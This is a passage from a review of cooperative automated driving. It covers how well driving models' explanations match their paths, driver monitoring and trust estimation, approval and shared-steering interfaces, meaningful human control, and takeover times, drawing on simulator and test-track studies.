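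The middle columns of this table give each effect as a percentage of the blank-camera effect. The last column shows how often a model's path ended on the left or right when its output indicated a move to that side.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Path matched stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 93% (187 of 202) |
| ORION | About 0% | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 49% (59 of 121) |
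| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Under 1% | 46% (71 of 155) |

AutoVLA's text described its path well but had little influence on it. Deleting the text changed the path more than reversing its meaning did. The most likely explanation is that the text and the path both follow from the same images and driving instructions. A driver could still use such text to predict which way the car is about to go, but it would be a poor guide to why.

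In the two Alpamayo models, from the chipmaker Nvidia, rewriting the decision had a larger effect on the path, but the stated direction matched the path no better than chance. For Alpamayo-1.5, the typical endpoint after "left" was one centimetre from the typical endpoint after "right". The test of direction may be too harsh, because it counts only which side the path ends on. Many of the models' statements concern small nudges within a lane, and on a road that curves to the right, a path that nudges left could still end on the right.

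Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. In the three models they tested this way, the new explanation never mentioned the missing object, so the explanations do respond to the scene. However, the trajectory did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

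An earlier study by Song and colleagues, which Manalu's group discusses, approached the question through training. Models could still plan well without generated reasoning, so Song's team described the reasoning as a by-product. Both studies concern research models, so neither shows how explanations work in cars on sale. But they give manufacturers good reason to run such tests before presenting generated text to drivers as the cause of a manoeuvre. A message derived directly from the planned path would be safer because it would describe the manoeuvre correctly, even if it left out the reason.

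### Adaptation and software updates

A driver's mental model of a car is useful only while the car keeps behaving the same way. Klein and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that making automation more adaptable can also make it less predictable. If a car learns to follow more closely because its driver seems impatient, the driver can no longer use the usual gap as a sign that the car has detected the vehicle in front.

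Adapting to the driver's state raises the same problem. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) suggest in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* that a driver who trusts the automation too much may need a longer warning before a takeover. That could help if the car estimates trust correctly. But because the warning time then varies, the driver can't learn how much to expect and may mistake a short warning for a fault.

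Software updates can change a car's behaviour overnight. Even an improvement can surprise a driver, for instance if the car used to wait for confirmation at a certain junction and now drives on. The two Alpamayo models give some idea of how much further training can change a model. They share an architecture and differ mainly in that Alpamayo-1.5 received an additional round of reinforcement learning. When Manalu and colleagues replaced the stated decision with one from another scene, the effect was about 2% of the blank-camera effect in Alpamayo-R1 and 14% in Alpamayo-1.5. A driver who had learned how far to rely on the older model's explanations would have had to relearn this for the newer one.

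Release notes that describe changes in behaviour ("the car no longer waits at mini-roundabouts") would probably help drivers more than a list of technical improvements. Manufacturers could also make the car adapt slowly and let drivers switch adaptation off. These measures don't help someone who borrows or rents the car and has never seen the notes.

### How a vehicle estimates the driver's state

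Driver monitoring works in three steps. Sensors record a signal, software uses it to estimate the driver's state, and a rule or another program determines the response. In a typical gaze system, an infrared camera films the driver's face. The software works out the direction of the head and eyes and assigns each glance to an area such as the road, a mirror or the driver's lap. If the eyes stay off the road for too long, the car sounds a warning. Errors can occur at any step. Sunglasses may hide the eyes, the software may mistake a glance at the mirror for one at a phone, or the time limit may be too long.

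| Signal | What the software infers | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and eyelids | Visual attention, drowsiness | The driver faces the road while daydreaming |
| Force or touch on the steering wheel | Hands on the wheel | One hand rests on the wheel and the other holds a phone |
| Heart rate, breathing, skin conductance | Drowsiness, stress, workload | An upsetting phone call looks like difficult traffic |
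| Mirror glances, head turns, early steering | The next manoeuvre | The driver checks a mirror with no plan to change lane |
| When the driver switches the automation on or off | Trust, perceived risk | The driver leaves it on out of habit |

Readiness, the driver's ability to take over safely in the time available, is harder to estimate than any of these. It depends on where the driver is looking, what they are holding, how alert they are and how much of the situation they have understood, and no sensor measures their understanding directly.

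Physiological sensors used to require electrodes or a wristband, which few drivers would wear on everyday trips. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MILD*, cite a system that estimates heart and breathing rates from ordinary video of the face. Their own system, Mediator-in-the-Loop-Driving, is meant for Level 2 cars and suggests actions but does not steer or brake. It uses cameras that face the driver and the road. One language model summarises what is happening inside and outside the car. A second model combines this summary with traffic rules, the vehicle's limits and the driver's preferences to suggest an action, such as a warning, a larger following gap or cooler air.

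On recordings of more than 30 drivers on real roads, the best versions of MILD labelled the driver's hands entirely correctly in 90% of clips, gaze in 81% and distraction in 48%. This measure counts a whole clip as an error if one label is wrong. On F1, which gives credit for partly correct labels, distraction scored 63%. Even so, the system was much better at detecting where the hands were than at recognising distraction, which is closer to what a car needs to detect. On a separate dataset, MILD identified the driver's behaviour in 88% of cases and emotion in 78%. Wang and colleagues do not report separate rates for false alarms and misses, so it is hard to tell which mistake MILD makes more often.

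Twenty drivers in China, aged 23 to 42, then rated the system's suggestions. In scenes where the driver was upset or behaving abnormally, the average rating for adequacy was 4.5 out of 5, but it fell to 2.9 when the researchers withheld the in-cabin information. This supports watching the driver and the road together, but the participants judged written suggestions rather than riding in a car that followed them. MILD is also too slow for emergencies. It analyses ten-second clips, updates every two seconds and can take about 1.5 seconds more to respond, so Wang and colleagues leave collision avoidance to the driving system.

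### Estimating trust, perceived risk and workload

Jeevanandam and Jain try to estimate what the driver thinks of the automation, which a camera cannot see. Most such estimators treat random influences on the driver as following a known probability distribution, usually a bell curve. Theirs assumes only that those influences stay within certain limits, and it keeps a whole set of possible states instead of a single best guess. The basic model is

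*x*(*k*+1) = *A* *x*(*k*) + *B* *u*(*k*) + *C* + *w*(*k*), with |*w*(*k*)| ≤ ε

*x* contains the driver's trust, perceived risk and workload at second *k*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The input *u* records whether the car is in a construction zone, and *w* stands for everything the model leaves out. The software fits *A*, *B*, *C* and the limits ε to each driver separately.

Every second, the software calculates which states the driver could have moved into, which enlarges the set of possible states. It then discards those that don't fit the driver's behaviour. One participant tended to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65. If that person switches it off, combinations of high trust and low perceived risk become less plausible. The driver sometimes rates all three states at a red light or stop sign, which narrows the set further. If no possible state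 remains, the model must be wrong, and the software refits it after the next rating.

The researchers tested this in a simulator with 20 licensed US drivers aged 19 to 33. The estimated set agreed with the driver's own rating at least 75% of the time for 11 of the 14 drivers whose results they list. These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because they seem to rest on only a handful of ratings per driver and a large set will agree with almost any rating. Among the four drivers with perfect scores, the average share of possible states that the set covered ranged from 0.4% to 38%.

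The estimator also predicted whether the driver would be using the automation later in the drive. Jeevanandam and Jain scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen moment of automated driving gets a higher predicted probability of automation use than a randomly chosen moment of manual driving. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Seconds ahead | Set-based estimator | Particle filter (probabilistic) | No updates during the drive |
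|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 45 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

With a minute's notice that a driver is likely to switch off the automation, the car could avoid starting a manoeuvre it would have to abandon. But AUC measures how well the estimator ranks moments and gives no false-alarm or miss rate for any particular decision. The method also uses no gaze or physiological data, and it interrupts drivers for ratings that many would ignore in daily use.

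The analysis excluded two drivers who crashed. It also excluded three who did not switch the automation on or off during the first part of the test, because the software could not learn what influenced them. Drivers who never turn the automation off may be the ones whose trust most needs checking. The simulated automation made no errors, so the experiment could not show whether the estimator can detect a driver who trusts a faulty system.

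### What false alarms and misses cost

A monitor that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong in most of its warnings. Suppose it checks a driver 1,000 times, once every ten seconds over nearly three hours, and the driver is distracted in 50 of those checks. If it catches 90% of the distraction and wrongly flags 10% of the attentive moments, the result is:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
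| Distracted (50 checks) | 45 | 5 missed |
| Attentive (950 checks) | 95 false alarms | 855 |

About two thirds of the warnings are false. The driver hears one every couple of minutes and may well start to ignore them, cover the camera or hang a weight on the wheel. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before a warning, but the monitor then misses more real distraction.

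Failing to detect an inattentive driver is harder to notice than a false alarm and can be more dangerous. At Level 2, it means nobody is watching for automation failures that occur without warning. Drivers may also learn to assume that their behavior is safe unless the car warns them. If it warns them after five seconds of looking at a phone, they may conclude that four seconds is fine.

How much evidence of distraction the car needs depends on what it will do next. A soft tone does little harm if the driver was attentive, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Slowing to a stop on a motorway is drastic and needs much better evidence. When the car is about to ask the driver to approve a manoeuvre, the worst error is to judge a distracted driver ready. Walch and Weber's proposal to ask only when the driver's ability is beyond doubt means accepting many false alarms to avoid that error.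 The car would often wait behind the van even though the driver was able to help.

### Why looking at the road does not prove attention

Even a perfect gaze tracker would only measure where the eyes are pointing. People can look straight at something and fail to notice it, especially when they are thinking about something else or do not expect to have to act.

In a 2018 paper, Trent Victor and colleagues reported a test-track study of what they called automation expectation mismatch. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's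 responsibility did not prevent these crashes.

These drivers would have passed a check of their gaze and hands, but they seem to have wrongly predicted what the car would do. After it had driven flawlessly for half an hour, they expected it to deal with the obstacle and realised too late that it would not. A driver monitor cannot easily detect this error, because a driver who calmly expects the car to brake looks much like one who is about to brake.

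A car could get more information by prompting the driver for a response that depends on what they have seen. In the van example, it might prompt the driver to confirm that the oncoming lane is clear instead of checking only that they have glanced at it. A careless driver could still confirm without looking properly, and frequent prompts would soon annoy people as much as false alarms do.

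## Directability, or how the driver changes what the vehicle does

A driver who has checked the oncoming lane also needs a way to act on what they saw. Directability requires a control that changes the car's plan soon enough to matter, and a way to take back an instruction that turns out to be wrong.

### Route, manoeuvre and steering

Walch, Sieber and colleagues, in *Towards Cooperative Driving*, divide driving into navigation, manoeuvre guidance, trajectory guidance and control. A driver handles the last two together, through the steering wheel and pedals, so there are three levels at which the driver can influence an automated car.

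| Level | What the driver can change | Time to decide | Usual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Which roads the car takes | Minutes | Navigation screen, voice |
| Manoeuvre | Whether and when to overtake, turn or stop | Seconds | Button, touchscreen, indicator lever |
| Steering | The exact path of the car | Fractions of a second | Steering wheel, sidestick |

A person who can influence the vehicle at one level of control cannot necessarily influence it at another. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi can change the destination but may be unable to stop it pulling out in front of a lorry. A driver who can nudge the car sideways within its lane may be unable to make it let a merging vehicle in.

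Route is the easiest level to share. Navigation systems have long offered several routes and let the driver choose, and a bad choice usually causes only a delay. A bad manoeuvre or steering input can cause a crash, and the driver has much less time to correct it.

### Ordering manoeuvres with Conduct-by-Wire

In *Conduct-by-wire*, Winner and Hakuli (2006) proposed a car that the driver commands one manoeuvre at a time. The driver might select "change lane to the left", and the car would find a gap, adjust its speed, steer across and follow the new lane until the next command. Flemisch, Bengler and colleagues describe this as cooperation mainly at the manoeuvre level, through an interface designed for delegating manoeuvres.

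The engineers needed a catalogue of driving functions that the car could combine into any manoeuvre. They began with what driver assistance could already do, such as following a lane or a vehicle, and then looked for journeys that these functions could not complete. Each failure showed that a function was missing or poorly built. With this approach, the driver can order only what is in the catalogue. For example, if a police officer waves the car onto the pavement to get round an accident, there may be no command for it.

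### Asking the driver for approval

Conduct-by-Wire keeps the driver occupied throughout the journey, whereas with an approval interface the automation chooses the manoeuvres and consults the driver only when it reaches a limit. In the procedure that Walch and colleagues tested, the car explains the problem and offers one or more solutions. If the driver picks one, the car carries it out. If the driver rejects them all or does not answer, the car issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond to that request, the car stops by itself.

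In one simulator study, 32 drivers watched film trailers until the car came up to a broken-down vehicle. In 238 of the 256 trials where the proposed solutions were legal, drivers accepted one. They typically took 10 to 12 seconds to choose, including time spent listening to the question. That is acceptable when the car can slow down behind an obstacle, but far too long in an emergency.

In another 128 trials, a no-entry sign made every proposed manoeuvre illegal, so the driver should have taken over. Drivers chose an illegal manoeuvre in 19 of these trials, even though the researchers had warned them that some proposals might break traffic rules. Three of the ten people who made this mistake reported trouble interpreting the sign. The others may have assumed that the car would propose only legal manoeuvres. An approval is therefore weak evidence that the driver has checked the proposal.

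### Thirty-two drivers and a surprise oncoming car

*Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) tested driver approval in a situation where a mistake could cause a head-on collision. The 32 participants, aged 24 on average, sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a two-lane rural road at 100 km/h. When the car caught up with a vehicle doing 70 km/h, which blocked its sensors, it followed 18 metres behind and displayed "Would you like to overtake?" on a touchscreen.

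Until that moment, the driver had been doing a memory task on the same screen. Letters appeared one at a time, and the driver judged whether each matched the previous letter or, in the harder version, the one before that. The task kept the driver's mind busy and drew their eyes away from the road.

Drivers could approve the manoeuvre in one of two ways:

- **Click:** one tap started the overtaking manoeuvre, and the button then turned into a cancel button.
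- **Hold:** the driver kept a finger on the button for the two or three seconds it took to reach the oncoming lane, and lifting it cancelled the manoeuvre.

Once in the oncoming lane, the car had a clear view and finished overtaking without help. If it detected oncoming traffic while pulling out, it returned to its lane and announced the reason.

Each driver first completed twelve test drives, six with each technique. Cars sometimes came the other way during these drives, but never when the system asked for approval. In the thirteenth drive, without warning, an oncoming car was about 246 metres away when the system asked for approval. The car was travelling at 100 km/h, so the two vehicles were closing at 170 km/h and would meet in just over five seconds. The driver only had to wait for it to pass. Half of the drivers used the hold button in this last drive and half used the click button.

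| What happened | Hold (16 drivers) | Click (16 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waited until the car had passed | 4 | 4 |
| Driver approved too early but cancelled, and the system never had to intervene | 3 | 1 |
| System intervened once | 8 | 5 |
| System intervened twice | 1 | 6 |

Only 25% of the drivers had neither a cancellation nor a system intervention. The system intervened in 56% of the hold trials and 69% of the click trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.47). More of the click drivers needed a second intervention because they approved again too early after the first. Walch and colleagues did not test this difference, and the numbers are small.

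The two buttons differed most clearly in how quickly drivers cancelled their own mistakes. The median was 120 milliseconds with the hold button and 2,040 milliseconds with the click button. When drivers cancelled, the oncoming car was typically still 164 metres away with the hold button, but only 92 metres away with the click button. Walch and colleagues recommend the hold button for this reason.

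These medians come from only five hold cancellations and three click cancellations, however. People usually need about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, not 120, so some of these drivers had probably noticed the car before their finger touched the screen. The touchscreen may also have been at fault. The researchers discarded four other hold cancellations, which came about 150 milliseconds after approval with no oncoming car present, because the screen had probably lost track of the finger. The same could have happened when a car was coming.

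The hold button is still likely to be quicker, because it works like the dead man's handle on a train, which stops the train when the driver lets go. One participant was startled by the oncoming car and lifted his finger by reflex. He thought that a second click would have occurred to him far too late. But a pothole can also shake a finger off the button. The researchers suggest using a physical button or an armrest that supports the hand. They also suggest ignoring very short releases, but this would delay every genuine cancellation by the length of the release being ignored.

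Drivers rated both techniques easy to use but gave the click button a slightly higher score when there was no oncoming traffic (a median of 90 out of 100, against 85). *Click or Hold* (Walch, Mühl and colleagues, 2018) had found a similar gap with 16 participants. As with the spoken messages Koo and colleagues tested, the version people prefer may not be the safest.

### What a safety net does to the driver's care

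Three quarters of the drivers approved an overtaking manoeuvre with a car coming towards them, partly because they could not see much. The researchers had made their car follow the vehicle ahead closely to provoke mistakes, and several participants complained about the view. The drivers had also learned from the twelve earlier drives that the road was clear whenever the system asked for approval.

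The safety net may also have made drivers less careful. One participant admitted that "one clicks too thoughtless on the overtake button". Another tried approving an overtake and then cancelling it to get a better view of the oncoming lane. Walch and colleagues suspect that some drivers approved repeatedly until the system allowed the overtake. One participant trusted the system much more after it stepped in, though it had done so only because he had made a mistake.

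The experiment cannot show how much the net contributed, because every driver had one. The arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose that drivers with no net wrongly approve 20 in every 1,000 overtaking manoeuvres, and that a net catches 90% of such errors. Dangerous manoeuvres fall to 2 in 1,000. If drivers come to depend on the net and make ten times as many errors, the number is back to 20. (These figures are invented.)

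The safety net also has to catch the errors that drivers make. In the experiment, the driver and the system complemented each other fairly well. Drivers corrected themselves when the oncoming car was far away, typically 170 to 190 metres at the moment of approval, and the system caught the cases where it was under 100 metres away. Fog could prevent both from detecting the car. Danger may also come from behind. Only 6 of the 27 drivers with usable eye-tracking data looked in the rear-view mirror before approving with a car coming towards them, so a safety net that monitored only the road ahead would have missed a motorcyclist who was already overtaking.

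Giving drivers a better view deals with the problem earlier. In *Should I stay or Should I go?* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2022), 27 drivers could move an automated car sideways within its lane to look past a slow van before deciding whether to approve overtaking it. The car would not cross the centre line, and drivers felt the limit through the steering wheel. They used the function in 83% of trials, and most often when the van blocked more of the view. In 486 trials, only five approvals ended in a collision or forced an oncoming vehicle to slow down. Oncoming traffic was light, so this result is not directly comparable with one from a test in which an oncoming car is timed to appear at the worst moment.

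Pichen and colleagues also compared two sets of controls. With the steering wheel and indicator lever, drivers took about 7 seconds to approve and kept their eyes on the road 97% of the time. With a touchscreen, they took about 14 seconds and looked at the road 77% of the time. This is a strong argument against putting an approval button on a central screen. However, 15 of the 27 drivers preferred the screen for the approval itself, and some disliked using the indicator because it already had another meaning.

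### Steering with loose and tight reins

Steering lets a driver give far finer instructions than a yes or no does. Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) modeled shared steering on horse riding in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*. A rider can read a map while the horse avoids trees and people, and the reins and saddle let the rider feel what the horse is doing. The rider can direct each movement with a tight rein or loosen it to let the horse choose more of the path. If the horse is unsure where to go, it slows down and tries to get the rider's attention.

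H-Mode applies this idea to driving. The driver holds a steering wheel or a sidestick, a control like a joystick, with motors that push back against the hand. In tight rein, the automation applies weak forces and the driver does most of the driving, while in loose rein the forces are strong and the driver needs to contribute only a little. H-Mode therefore lets the driver influence both manoeuvres and steering, whereas Conduct-by-Wire mostly leaves the steering to the car.

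In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) had ten drivers use a control stick on a winding simulated road at up to 50 km/h. If the car began to leave its lane, the stick gave a tick, then vibrated, then pushed the car back, a sequence the researchers called a "virtual gravel pit". The drivers also did a visual search task, completing about 7 searches when driving manually and 35 under full automation, when they could take their hand off the stick.

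At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a bend and sounded a warning. All five drivers using full automation left the road, while all five driving with a loose rein stayed on it, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. Even with only ten drivers, a split this clean would be unlikely by chance (about 1 in 126), but Flemisch and colleagues call the data preliminary, and the test covered only a failure that came with a warning. The loose-rein drivers probably did better because they already had a hand on the stick and were helping to steer through the bend.

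### The torque on the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, driver and automation apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, and each can feel or measure what the other is doing. The wheel responds to the sum of the torques, or turning forces:

*J* × α = *D* + *A* − *R*

*D* is the torque from the driver, *A* is the torque from the automation, and *R* is the resistance from the tyres and friction. *J* is the inertia of the steering system, and α is how quickly its rotation speeds up. Torque is in newton metres (N m). Producing 1 N m at the rim of a typical steering wheel takes about as much force as holding up a half-litre bottle of water.

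A simple automated controller behaves like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle it has calculated:

*A* = *K* × (calculated angle − actual angle)

*K* is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose it is 0.1 N m per degree. The automation has failed to detect a motorcycle, and its target angle for the wheel is 10 degrees to the left. The driver has seen the motorcycle and holds the wheel 5 degrees to the right. The wheel is 15 degrees from the automation's target, so the automation pulls left with 1.5 N m. Ignoring *R*, the driver has to pull right with 1.5 N m to keep the wheel still.

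George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, count conflict only when the two torques point in opposite directions and exceed 0.2 N m, and measure it by multiplying them. Conflict in this example is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the engineers doubled the stiffness, the driver would need 3 N m to hold the same angle, and conflict would rise to 9.

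Choosing *K* is hard because the car cannot predict whether the driver or the automation will be wrong. A stiff spring helps keep a distracted driver in the lane, but it also means the driver needs more force to override the automation when it steers toward a motorcycle. A soft spring is easy to override but gives less help.

Traded control avoids a prolonged struggle by letting only the driver or the automation steer at any one time. In George and colleagues' version, the automation gave way once the driver applied more than 0.2 N m, about the torque from a finger resting on the rim. It gradually took over again after the driver's torque stayed below that level for more than a second. The drawback is that the switch changes the force on the wheel just as the driver is trying to correct the car. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* proposes shared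 steering partly so that drivers can intervene without switching the automation off.

The same addition works for speed. In *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025) add a correction from the automation to the acceleration that the driver requests. One version of their controller keeps the correction small to preserve the driver's authority, which sacrificed some stability and efficiency in simulations. A driver can feel the automation disagree through a motorised steering wheel, but would not feel the correction through an ordinary pedal. If the automation cancelled out half of the driver's braking, the car would just seem to have weak brakes.

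### Shared and traded control in a silent failure

George and colleagues compared shared and traded control during silent failures. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited from the university in Delft, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. They had no pedals and the car kept to 50 km/h, so they could only steer. On each drive of about 100 seconds, they had to overtake slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic.

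Each person drove once manually, then four times with shared control and four times with traded control, in random order. In every automated drive, the automation's path would take the car into a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

| Measure | Result with shared control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster | *p* < 0.001 |
| Peak torque from the driver | Lower | *p* < 0.001 |
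| Smallest time to collision | Longer | *p* = 0.03 |
| Number of driver interventions | Higher | *p* < 0.001 |
| Conflict between the torques | No detectable difference | *p* = 0.42 |
| Smoothness of the path (jerk) | No detectable difference | *p* = 0.36 |

The researchers had expected less conflict with shared control but did not find it. A sample of 24 could have missed a modest difference, so the result does not prove that the two methods produce equal conflict. One possible explanation is that shared control involves many small disagreements and traded control a few sharp ones, which would fit the higher number of interventions and lower peak torque under shared control.

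The difference in reaction time is large, but George and colleagues measured reactions differently in the two conditions. With shared control, they counted the driver as reacting when the torques came into conflict. With traded control, they used the shift in authority. A driver who keeps a firm grip while the automation starts to turn the wheel could produce conflict before making any decision, so some of the advantage may come from the measurement. The longer time to collision does not depend on these definitions and also favours shared control, though the evidence for it is weaker.

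The participants also had reason to expect these failures, since they knew that the automation might cause collisions and met eight failures in about 14 minutes. The drivers on Victor's test track, by contrast, had half an hour of flawless automation before the obstacle appeared. George and colleagues describe both control methods as simple versions built for contrast, without refinements such as takeover requests. The results support keeping the driver's hands involved, but they do not show how well shared control would work after months of uneventful commuting.

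### Meaningful human control

George and colleagues wanted to assess meaningful human control, of which a quick reaction is only part. Under this principle, people should keep control of automated systems and responsibility for them even when the systems act by themselves. The two conditions are tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that at least one person can properly bear responsibility for what the system does.

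In the motorcycle example, the automation fails the first condition because its planned path does not reflect the reason everyone involved has to avoid the motorcyclist. The second condition is not met if the law blames a driver who had no realistic chance to react, because the person held responsible must have been able to prevent the crash.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had translated these conditions into four properties, and George's group turned three of them into questions for drivers.

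| Property | What drivers rated after each drive |
|---|---|
| The system has clear moral and practical limits and stays within them | Not rated, because both control methods had the same limits |
| People and automation have compatible representations of each other and the situation | Whether the vehicle understood them, whether they understood it, and whether the two worked towards the same goal |
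| People have the ability and authority to control the outcome | Whether they had sufficient control |
| Each action is linked to a person who is aware of being responsible | Whether they felt responsible |

The third property is closest to directability, and it separates ability from authority. A driver may have the authority to overrule the automation at any time but lack the strength, time or awareness to do it.

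In drives with more torque conflict, drivers felt less understood by the vehicle (*p* = 0.001). This was the only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings that the data supported, though it remains significant after correction for the 15 tests. The automation followed a fixed path and did not adapt to drivers, so they were rating how well its settings happened to suit them. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel better understood by softening the steering, without making the car any better at detecting what they want.

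Drivers' sense of control was also misleading. Those who reacted later to the failure tended to report more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may leave a stronger impression of having done something. Drivers also seemed to feel more in control with shared control than with traded control, but the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory. They stress that the perception of control does not show that the driver has it.

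Drivers felt fairly responsible with both shared and traded control. But one said they felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force them into a movement, and another said the same about traded control when it left them nothing to do with the wheel.

### When the vehicle should refuse

A car can be directable without obeying every instruction. In *Cooperative Overtaking*, the car pulled back in when it detected an oncoming vehicle, even if the driver had approved the manoeuvre. A design that continued overtaking in that situation would be hard to defend.

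*Strong Together* (2020) tested a more limited form of control with 24 drivers. The simulated car sometimes waited at a crossing for a pedestrian who did not want to cross, or hesitated to turn left through oncoming traffic. Drivers could press "Go" or "Stop", or use a short dialogue with the car to choose a gap in the traffic. The car would not take a gap that was too small. At the crossing, using the buttons saved about as much time as taking over the wheel.

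Drivers reported much more autonomy with either interface than when they had no influence, but less than when they could take over completely. A few described the control as insufficient or even deceptive. This criticism is reasonable, because a "Go" button that works only when the car has already assessed that it is safe to go can shorten an overcautious wait but cannot correct that assessment.

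The harm done by a wrong refusal depends on the instruction. A car that wrongly refuses to overtake stays behind the van and loses some time, but if it wrongly refuses to brake or swerve, someone may die. The car can therefore be strict about instructions to proceed, but it should very rarely block an instruction to stop or steer away from something.

The car's reason for refusing a driver's command also matters. An oncoming vehicle on the radar is positive evidence of danger, but a map that shows no obstacle is a much weaker reason to overrule a driver who is swerving. The driver may be avoiding something the sensors have missed. In George's experiment, a car that blocked every departure from its planned path would have hit the motorcyclist every time.

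Legal limits are less clear. A car could refuse to cross a solid line or enter a closed road, and the 19 illegal choices in *Towards Cooperative Driving* suggest that such refusals would be useful. But drivers sometimes need to break a rule, for instance to let an ambulance through. Meaningful human control does not by itself require the car to obey the driver, because the relevant people also include legislators, manufacturers and other road users. A car that keeps to the speed limit against the driver's wishes may still be responding to human reasons. The same conflict arises when instructions come from remote staff.

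After seeing how often drivers approved too early, Walch and colleagues suggested that the car should also decline an approval if driver monitoring indicates that the driver has not checked the traffic. This seems sensible for overtaking, but refusing braking or emergency steering for the same reason would be dangerous, because an inattentive driver who looks up at the last second and brakes may still be right.

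Whatever the reason, the driver needs to know that the car has refused. Otherwise they may press the button again or assume that the manoeuvre is about to start. Approvals should also expire. If the car in *Strong Together* could not act at once, it waited for the next safe gap. But a driver's approval of one gap is weak evidence that they would approve another ten seconds later, when a cyclist may have arrived.

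A car can resist the driver's steering while still yielding to a firm enough push. In the lane-keeping design that Flemisch and colleagues describe, drivers signal that they are leaving the lane deliberately by pushing past a set force. This threshold has to be low enough for a weak or injured driver to overcome and high enough that an arm resting on the wheel does not exceed it, and no single value is likely to suit everyone.

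## Handing control back to the driver

Drivers who override the car have already noticed a problem, but in a requested takeover the car detects the problem first, and the driver may be busy with an email. The driver then has only a few seconds to get ready to drive competently again.

### From the signal to a stable car

A requested takeover goes roughly like this:

1. The software detects that it is approaching a limit, such as a blocked lane or missing lane markings.
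2. The car issues the takeover request.
3. The driver looks up at the road.
4. The driver takes hold of the wheel and finds the pedals, perhaps after putting something down.
5. The driver works out what is happening and chooses a response.
6. The driver brakes or steers.
7. The driver brings the car back to a steady speed and position.

The steps can overlap, and a driver in a hurry may brake before finishing step 5. Takeover time usually means the interval from the request to the first deliberate braking or steering. The time budget is the interval from the request until the car reaches its limit.

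At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres a second, so it travels about 194 metres in a time budget of 7 seconds. A driver who takes 3 seconds to act has used up 83 of those metres. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds, which would be 278 metres at the same speed. If the car has to hand back control because of an obstacle, its sensors must recognise the obstacle from at least that far away.

### Five seconds or seven

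*"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the most influential early experiments. Its 32 participants, all BMW employees, sat in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visual search task on a tablet or a built-in screen. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing an accident in their lane, and a tone and an icon signalled them to take over. Half had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck and half had 7. A separate group drove the same route manually, with no warning.

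| | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the accident at the request | 167 m | 233 m |
| Average time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with less time to take over reacted sooner, but three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The middle lane happened to be empty, but in both groups only a minority of those who changed lane looked over their shoulder.

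A time budget of seven seconds later became common in takeover experiments. The original data only weakly support treating it as a safe minimum, because only 13 drivers in the 7-second group remained in the analysis and their peak acceleration was still three times that of the manual drivers. The difference in acceleration between the two time budgets could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42). In a 2017 review, Walch and colleagues suggested 10 seconds instead.

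### Takeover times across 129 studies

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study give the clearest evidence of why takeover times differ.

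| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Other traffic nearby (few studies) | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |

Drivers take longer to take over when they are given more time, which suggests that takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability. In one study, people who had to brake for a bright red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds on average. In another, where the takeover request started a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time can mean that the driver is being careful.

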